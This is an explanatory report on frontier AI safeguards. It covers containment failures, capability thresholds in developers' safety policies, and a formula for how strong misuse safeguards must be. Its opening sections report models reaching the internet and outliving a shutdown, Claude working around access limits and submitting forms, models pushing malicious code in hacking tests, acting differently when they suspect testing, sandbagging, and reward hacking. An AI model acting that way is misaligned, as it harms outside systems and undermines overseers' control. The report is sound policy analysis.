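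The November measures also address the failed shutdown. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a research job's output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. In September the model ran for up to 2 hours and 45 minutes after reaching the internet. If detection had taken just as long, but the halt order had come immediately and taken effect within 35 seconds, the model would have run for less than 16 minutes. Nearly all of that time is detection, so faster monitoring would now shorten an incident more than a faster halt would. But OpenAI also had an automatic shutdown in September, and it failed, so the faster halt will help only if the new system works when a model reaches the internet.

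### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less dramatic behaviour, from which we may learn more about everyday use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal and considered the behaviour much less serious than the incidents it had disclosed in July.

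According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the detailed cases arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and form filling. The July incidents all happened in hacking tests, where one might expect an agent to attack things. In most of the October cases, Claude couldn't complete an ordinary task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this persistence. It is hard to train away entirely because users value it when the obstacle is a software bug.

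Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of these failures if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check their security and monitoring. It can't do the same for its customers, who give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on alignment training and classifiers.

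### How containing a model differs from stopping misuse

A sandbox is software, and frontier models are getting better at breaking software. OpenAI judged in September that Astra, given the right tools and access, can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Human attackers are improving too, especially with AI help. A developer can try to stop its model from helping them, but it can't withhold a model's abilities from the model itself. Each new model is therefore harder to contain with safeguards built for the previous one. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitoring is also becoming harder.

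Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5's main stated reason for not attacking was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, which a more capable model might overcome. But greater capability doesn't always bring more attacks. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, had rates of 0.3% and 0%.

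These rates are hard to interpret because a model may act differently if it notices it is being tested. By contrast, a misuse filter works the same way whether a prompt comes from a tester or a criminal. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back. Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% rate could be too high. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so their low rates could be too low. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

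The danger can also come earlier. A developer can finish its misuse filters before release, but a model may take an unauthorised action before then. Hacking tests are especially risky because their filters are switched off. A short review before internal use may not catch the problem. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff broader use of Mythos Preview as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards. The institute wants developers to rely less on pre-deployment tests and more on gradual rollout, live monitoring and incident handling.

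On the other hand, a developer can study and retrain its own model, which it can't do with a human attacker. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had earned high scores by cheating, or could have. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better. Fixing such environments should therefore remove one cause of the danger, though Anthropic doesn't think it is the only one. In a spring review, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including cheating and broken tasks.

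*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, because nobody can yet count on a model to behave well. A laboratory can get closer to this by disconnecting the test environment from the network. Customers, however, want agents that send email, change software and use websites, all of which require outside access. Their protection depends more on narrow permissions, human approval, monitoring and how well the developer has trained the model.

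## Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Strict safeguards cost money and block legitimate work, so developers don't apply them to every model. The leading companies instead follow an if-then rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company has described in advance, then specified safeguards must be in place before the company takes a particular next step. That step is usually public release, but for the most dangerous abilities it can be further development.

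A company that waits until its model is finished to decide which safeguards it needs has a commercial reason to conclude that its current ones are enough. If it has already published a rule requiring stronger safeguards at specific capability thresholds, its engineers know what they need to build and outsiders can notice when the company breaks it. The rule can still fail if the company picks the wrong capabilities, misjudges what its model can do, or doesn't have the required safeguards ready when a model reaches a threshold.

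### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has two levels in each field. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far more than California's law requires for a catastrophe.

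| Field | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower level | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Requires ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Requires strong security, and misuse safeguards before release |
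| Weapons, upper level | Can "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4, which it had not yet defined | Critical: can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can make a biological threat without human help. Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Hacking, lower level | No threshold, only continuing study | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Requires strong security and safeguards against both misuse and misaligned models |
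| Hacking, upper level | No threshold | Critical: can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or can attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a goal. Development halts, as above |
| AI research, lower level | Can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Requires ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | High: as useful as giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Requires strong security |
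| AI research, upper level | Can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Requires at least ASL-4 security | Critical: can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Development halts, as above |

The two companies' lower thresholds for weapons are similar, but OpenAI compares its models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could look harmless because it adds little to what the previous one offered.

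The largest difference is in hacking. In 2025 Anthropic thought that the ability to find and combine unknown software flaws might need stronger safeguards, but it set no threshold, partly because defenders could use the same ability. Eleven months later, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the first level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Judging this requires testing the model and estimating how many people would try to cause harm and how often they would succeed. When a model reaches a level, DeepMind reviews a safety case before release. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*,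 DeepMind is the only one of twelve developers whose policy covers harmful manipulation of people as well as weapons, hacking and AI research.

These policies change often. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the company replaced version 2.2 with a complete rewrite in February 2026 and had reached version 3.2 by May. In September 2026, OpenAI was still using the definition of Critical from version 2 of its own policy, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that the company was preparing a new version.

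### Judging whether a model has crossed

Full testing takes time, so a company first decides which models need it. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic did a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully assessed. (Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods.) It also did one after six months of smaller improvements, because better fine-tuning and better ways of using a model can make an existing model more dangerous.

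Automated tests come first because they are cheap and easy to repeat. They are better at ruling out dangerous capabilities than at proving them. Anthropic reasoned that if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, it couldn't replace a researcher either, so harder tests could be skipped. A high score is harder to interpret, since a model may answer exam questions about viruses very well and still be little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

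Low scores can also mislead if testers don't bring out everything the model can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it would then either work around the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

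Specialists then try to use the model for dangerous work and compare it with earlier models. They can notice things that a score doesn't capture, but they may disagree with each other, and they can't measure how much the model would help a beginner.

The most direct way to measure that is a trial that randomly gives some novices the model and others only ordinary tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one such trial, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Participants attempted tasks resembling the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

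This is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that even if ten had done so with AI and five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

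The trial provides even less evidence about the models of late 2026, because those models are more capable and people have had another year to learn how to use them. It also tested beginners, so its results don't apply to thresholds that concern experts or state programmes. Researchers could run a new trial to answer these questions for a newer model, but Hong and colleagues published about half a year after their participants left the laboratory, and developers now release several models in that time.

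Companies therefore have to decide before they have the best evidence. In 2025, Anthropic dealt with this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The case for this policy is that releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards is a much worse mistake than putting strong safeguards on a harmless one. If it were 100 times as bad, and the safeguards worked, strong safeguards would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeded 1 in 101, or about 1%. The ratio of 100 is invented, but for weapons that could kill thousands of people the true ratio is probably higher.

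### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used this rule to strengthen its safeguards in May 2025. Its previous best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the lower weapons threshold to need only the ordinary protections, called ASL-2. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next top model whether or not it had established by then that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted the protections working before they were necessary, and it expected to have to fix problems in the first version.

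Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved unlike any they had tested before. These results didn't prove that Opus 4 could significantly help a beginner make a weapon, and Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model. Anthropic said it might return the model to ASL-2 if it found that Opus 4 couldn't provide such help. It did establish that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, did not come close to the ASL-3 threshold.

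Anthropic called the decision precautionary, but its own policy left it little choice because it could not show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to think that the extra protection was unnecessary for models of that generation. But its results came out nine months after the launch. Until then, a company that waited for them would have had to either hold the model back or release it with protections that might have been too weak.

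The same rule proved harder to apply to AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold for automating its researchers' work, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required, and it replaced the policy two weeks later.

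### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest hacking threshold in its framework. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level, and the 2025 text had not specified any. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were now strong enough for release.

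OpenAI slowed down and strengthened its protections before release, as its rule intends. But a plain reading of the framework suggests a complete halt, and work that met the new controls continued. The company also had to work out what Critical safeguards were when it already had a model that needed them.

The evidence for the rating was strong but not conclusive. OpenAI's main published examples were attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, but its definition of the rating refers to many critical systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on tests by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets".

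On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of the second half of OpenAI's definition, which concerns new kinds of attack on hardened targets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network on which models can practise attacks. The network has no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for the company's systems, and were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

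GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

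AISI said the results show how quickly hacking ability has advanced since April. They also fit most of OpenAI's definition of Critical, since the models devised new techniques and were given only a goal. The attacks may not count as "end-to-end", however, because a mistake in the router settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outer computers. It is also doubtful that the network was "hardened". Its machines had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system was responding to attacks. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates issued since September.

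The missing defenders matter because an attacker in a real company has to avoid notice for hours. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the new model was hardly better. The models' misuse safeguards were also off, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the models as below the threshold. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that had helped review the network's design, told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

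### What the policies commit companies to

These two cases involve the companies with the most detailed policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI first published in December 2025, compares the policies of twelve developers. The researchers based 65 criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. The researchers scored each policy from 0% to 100% on each criterion. One researcher did the first scoring in each area, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

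Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%, so criteria that nobody in the industry knows how to meet can't fully explain the low scores.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. A policy can also earn marks for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The scoring involves judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which has since been replaced.

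One objection to this system is that companies choose their own thresholds and can move them when a model gets close. At least one company has done this. A draft of xAI's policy contained specific thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final policy, published the following month, no longer contained them. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so a company can use a competitor's weak safeguards to justify its own.

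Defenders of self-imposed thresholds can reply that companies know their models best, and that publishing a threshold at least lets others see when a company backs away from it. OpenAI also gave its own model its highest rating and delayed part of the release, even though this put it at a disadvantage. That shows that a self-imposed rule can bind a company, but not that it will keep doing so when the disadvantage grows. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

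A second complaint is that the wording is vague. Neither Anthropic's 2025 policy nor OpenAI's gives a number that would settle whether an AI that makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed provides "significant" help. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Part of the answer is that a precise number is useful only if someone can measure it, and the trial by Hong and colleagues shows how hard that is.

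Companies can still make their wording clearer. The first text of Anthropic's rewritten policy described AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI improves. These differ because a team that is twice as productive may still have to wait for the same computers. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. SaferAI also found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in passages about major steps such as pausing development. Difficulty of measurement can't excuse these phrases, because they leave open what the company will do even when everyone agrees about what the model can do.

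### Sudden jumps

Thresholds also depend on testers noticing a dangerous ability in time, and the AISI result shows how quickly such an ability can appear. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the simulated network, while its successor always did. A company that tested only whether its model could complete the whole attack would have had no warning.

Tests of separate skills can give some warning that models may soon manage longer attacks. If each step of a 20-step attack works 85% of the time and the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds only about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A modest improvement in each skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the success rate of the whole attack. In Irregular's tests of individual tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, and GPT-6 Astra scored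 100% in both. Sol's scores were a sign that the next model might manage much longer attacks.

Developers can also leave a safety margin, so that stronger safeguards apply before a model reaches the dangerous level. This requires them to predict how fast ability will grow. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in computing scale, but in 2024 Anthropic admitted that it couldn't make such predictions with confidence and had relied partly on rough estimates. Frequent testing and the rule for doubtful cases help more, because neither needs an accurate forecast. But the testing has to be very frequent. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in hacking. By early August, about six months later, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed smaller improvements to build up for the same length of time before a new full assessment.

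## Why greater capability calls for stronger safeguards

A capability threshold is the point at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards, but defining one doesn't explain why a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states that "as model capabilities increase, so will the need for stronger safeguards." The argument for this conclusion has three premises.

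1. Without safeguards, a more capable model would cause more harm on average. It gives each attacker more help, makes worse attacks possible, or lets people attempt attacks that were beyond them before.
2. The amount of harm that people should tolerate from a model does not rise with its capability.
3. Safeguards reduce harm by stopping some share of the attempts to misuse the model.

Safeguards on a more capable model must therefore let a smaller share of attempts through.

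### The formula

For misuse, the expected yearly harm from a model is

N × b × s × H

where N is the number of serious attempts per year to cause harm with the model's help, b is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, s is how much the model's help then raises the attempt's chance of success, and H is the harm if it succeeds. To keep expected harm at or below a ceiling R, the safeguards need

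b ≤ R / (N × s × H)

Here b applies to a whole project, which may last months, so it can be much higher or lower than the rate at which a filter misses individual prompts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers make 100 serious attempts a year, that the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.001, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Without safeguards, the model would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If the limit is 10 deaths a year, b, the safeguards' failure rate, can be at most 1%. The next model attracts twice as many attackers and gives each of them ten times as much help, so it would cause 20,000 deaths a year without safeguards, and b can be at most 0.05%. If the developer kept the old safeguards and they still failed 1% of the time, the new model would cause an average of 200 deaths a year.

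The formula also covers models that need no safeguards. If N × s × H is below R, then b can be 100%. A developer makes this argument when it tests a model and finds it too weak to help anyone cause harm. A sensible capability threshold lies somewhat below the point where N × s × H reaches R.

The formula underestimates the added harm when a model attracts new attackers. It counts only the part of their chance of success that comes from the model's help, but people who would never have tried without the model add their whole chance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes this harm by subtracting the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it, letting the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage all change. If the 100 new attackers in the example would each have had a 0.001 chance of success unaided, they add another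 1,000 deaths to the 20,000. Safeguards prevent those extra deaths only if the attackers they block give up instead of trying without the model.

Anterola and colleagues also tried a similar calculation for hacking. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculated that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would otherwise have. This percentage corresponds to b, but it also reflects how many attackers can reach the model.

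Most of their inputs are their own assumptions, and the $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They took the $1 billion figure from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. The annual total for public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range, so they treat only that result as solid. Whether restricting access to vetted users would be enough depends on the assumptions.

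### Safety cases

Once a developer has worked out how small b must be, it has to show that its safeguards achieve this. Testing provides an estimate of b, but the full argument also needs the other inputs and a reason to think the safeguards will keep working. Engineers in other industries set out such arguments in a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Google DeepMind adopts this definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and describes two kinds of case for misuse. The developer can argue that a weak model isn't able to help with the harm, but for a capable model it has to argue that its safeguards keep the danger under control.

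*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a case of the second kind for an imaginary developer. The developer's chatbot could help novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer's main claim is that the chatbot doesn't raise expected harm above a stated threshold. It supports this with three other claims: that the chatbot could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along one identified route, that the safeguards keep the risk from that route low enough, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

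The claim about the safeguards needs the most evidence. Testers more skilled than the novices and at least as well equipped try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes them. A separate test estimates how much time an attacker would lose to account bans. Experts then estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how much damage a successful attempt would do, and how long novices are willing to keep trying.

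In this model, safeguards slow the attacker down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice using an unprotected chatbot would have a 5% chance of success after 100 days of work. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches 5% only on day 160, and many novices will have given up by then. The model therefore replaces the fixed b and s of the simple formula with a curve that relates effort to success. This is more realistic for a long project, but it requires estimates of how long attackers will persist.

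Under the safety case, the developer also keeps testing after release, and if it predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the threshold because novices needed time to use the jailbreak, so a one-month response was fast enough. That response would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, a problem they leave open.

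Much of the evidence in the example is expert judgment, including the estimates of attempts and damage. The case also depends on the model behaving in tests as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues supported this assumption partly by arguing that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That was easier to believe in May 2025 than it is now, when some models often suspect they are being tested. Their other reason, that even a misaligned model would be unlikely to want to help novices cause mass harm, has held up better.

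A false assumption can invalidate a safety case. OpenAI found this in September 2026, when its model reached the internet although the safety case had assumed it could not. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run continues in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

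For a model's own actions, N becomes the number of tasks in which the model could do serious damage. Greater capability lowers the permitted b, because the model could do more harm, and may raise the actual b, because the model is better at escaping its sandbox. The evidence has to improve too. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the argument that a model won't commit sabotage can at first be simple and rely on the model's limited abilities. Once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, Anthropic wants developers to consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence.

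### Graded protection in other fields

Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for chemical plants use nearly the same formula. If a tank would exceed its safe pressure once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most one in every 500 times it is needed. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts such systems into four safety integrity levels. For systems that rarely have to act, level 1 requires a failure rate below 10%, and each higher level divides that limit by ten. In the invented example above, the permitted failure rate falls from 1%, the upper limit of level 2, to 0.05%, in the middle of level 3.

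Engineers can estimate how often a tank's valve will fail from the records of thousands of similar valves. Attackers, however, look for weak points in an AI system's safeguards, choose the inputs most likely to get through, and share what works. A failure rate measured last month may therefore be a poor guide to next month's.

Biosafety levels match containment to the danger a microbe poses, without relying on estimates of how often containment fails. At level 1, laboratories handle microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets because they handle viruses such as Marburg, which kill many of the people they infect and have few treatments. The level depends partly on whether a treatment exists, so better medicine can justify weaker containment. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on this system. Unlike a known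 virus, which stays much the same from year to year, a model can become more dangerous after release as people find better ways to use it.

The research organisation RAND grades security for model parameters by the attacker it should stop, with five levels that run from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic's version 3.4 recommends roughly level 4 for a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects the measures to be similar to those for a less dangerous model, but strong enough that even a well-funded team couldn't reliably jailbreak or steal the model. Stronger safeguards in this sense can stop more capable attackers, which a single failure rate doesn't measure.

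Anthropic no longer builds its recommendations on fixed levels. It says it can't yet specify far in advance which safeguards future models will need, so it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. This approach is closer to a safety case than to a biosafety level. It is also harder to enforce than fixed levels, because developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, as Anthropic concedes.

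### Does more capability mean more harm?

In hacking, the evidence for the first premise is good. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed all ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while Mythos Preview, released in April, succeeded in six of ten.

A simulation doesn't measure damage to real companies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware attacks on smaller firms. In seven of the nine, access to the best AI of 2025 raised the estimated harm. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts by each, a higher chance of success and greater damage, with no single factor dominating. Because several terms in the formula can grow together, the permitted b can shrink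 quickly.

The link between greater capability and greater risk is less clear in biology. An attacker has to complete every stage, from planning the weapon to releasing it, and AI has so far helped most with planning. If a model raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to 100%, it can at most double the overall chance, as long as the later stages stay just as hard. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because an attacker may have several ways to obtain the same material and laboratory automation is starting to reduce the need for hands-on skill.

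In Anthropic's trials, help with weapons planning did not rise steadily from one model to the next. Anterola and colleagues report that Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on a weapons-planning exercise by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but testers judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so these differences may be noise, but they are still a reason to tie safeguards to measured dangerous abilities, as capability thresholds do, rather than to general capability.

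### Defenders gain too

More capable models also help defenders, and better defence lowers s or H. Anthropic considered this in 2025 when justifying its lower weapons threshold. It argued that many more people could cause mass harm and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that common attacks, such as phishing and ordinary malware, account for about $49.7 billion of the $67.9 billion in harm from hacking. They think defensive AI is most mature against these attacks. If it prevented three quarters of the harm they cause, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and the permitted access would rise from 1.5% to 3.3%. If it prevented all of it, the permitted access would be 5.5%, still less than four times the original level. On these figures, developers could not relax the requirement much further unless defence also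 worked against sophisticated intrusions.

AI can also help developers improve safeguards. Anthropic wants its own search for jailbreaks, which would probably be heavily automated, to outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programmes. This could make it easier to build safeguards as strong as a model needs, though it wouldn't reduce how strong they need to be.

### How much harm to tolerate

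The second premise is too strong. People may reasonably accept more risk from a model that does more good, and under its current policy Anthropic considers whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Suppose people accept 20 deaths a year from the stronger model in the example instead of 10. Then b can be at most 0.1%, a limit still ten times stricter than before. The limit would stay at 1% only if they accepted 200 deaths a year. The argument therefore needs only a weaker premise, that tolerable harm grows more slowly than the harm an unprotected model would do. This is plausible for weapons of mass destruction, especially since the people an attack kills may have gained little from the model.

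Few companies state their ceiling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company without an explicit ceiling still sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are good enough. Outsiders then have trouble judging whether the ceiling is reasonable or noticing when it rises.

A ceiling also doesn't imply that b should be as low as possible. If a stricter filter cut expected deaths from 10 a year to 5, but blocked medical research that would have saved 20 lives, it would do more harm than good. Clymer and colleagues similarly worry that overly cautious evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Trusted access reduces the conflict between preventing misuse and allowing beneficial research.

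### One number for strength

The third premise treats the strength of safeguards as one number, but a model can have strong protections in one field and weak ones in another. FAR.AI's tests for its *AI Security Leaderboard* found large differences in safeguard strength between companies and between fields, and some safeguards were quick and cheap to break. A developer therefore needs a separate value of b for each route to harm, and has to add up the results.

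Averages over attackers can also mislead, because the people who are best at getting past safeguards may also be the best at using what they learn. Suppose that 90 of the 100 attackers in the first example are novices and 10 are experts. The safeguards fail against 0.1% of novices and 5% of experts, an average of 0.59%. The model's help raises a novice's chance of success by 0.0005 and an expert's by 0.0055, which averages 0.001 as before. With these averages, the formula gives about 6 deaths a year, below the ceiling of 10. Calculating the deaths separately for each group gives a total of about 28, and experts cause nearly all of them.

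### Guesses as inputs

Anterola and colleagues note that there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody can observe their number, success rate or harm. Cybersecurity has far more data, yet experts still disagree. Murray and colleagues asked nine of them to estimate how AI would affect one type of ransomware attack. Their answers varied most for quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage. When the researchers used a language model to imitate experts, some of its estimates of these quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The researchers recommend against using the study's exact numbers to make decisions.

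Errors in these estimates also multiply. If N, s and H could each be three times too high or too low, the 1% limit in the example could be anywhere from 0.04% to 27%. A developer can't use such an uncertain calculation to justify a release unless its safeguards are far better than the central estimate requires.

The case for strengthening safeguards is more robust because it depends on how the inputs change, not on their exact size. If a developer overestimates the danger of both its old and new models tenfold, the new model still needs safeguards that fail one-twentieth as often as the old model's. This reasoning fails only if the developer misjudges how the two models compare, which it can test more directly.

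### When no safeguard is strong enough

Suppose the best available safeguards for the stronger model in the example fail 0.5% of the time. The expected toll is then 100 deaths a year, ten times the ceiling. If the developer can't lower b, it has to change something else. It could restrict access, but that would have to cut serious attempts from 200 to 20. It could remove dangerous material from the training data to lower s. Or it could delay release, which helps only if its safeguards or other people's defences improve in the meantime.

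If none of these is enough, the developer shouldn't release the model. Even an unreleased model can be stolen or take harmful actions inside the company. If those risks alone exceed the ceiling, the developer shouldn't train it. OpenAI follows this logic at its Critical level, where it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model.

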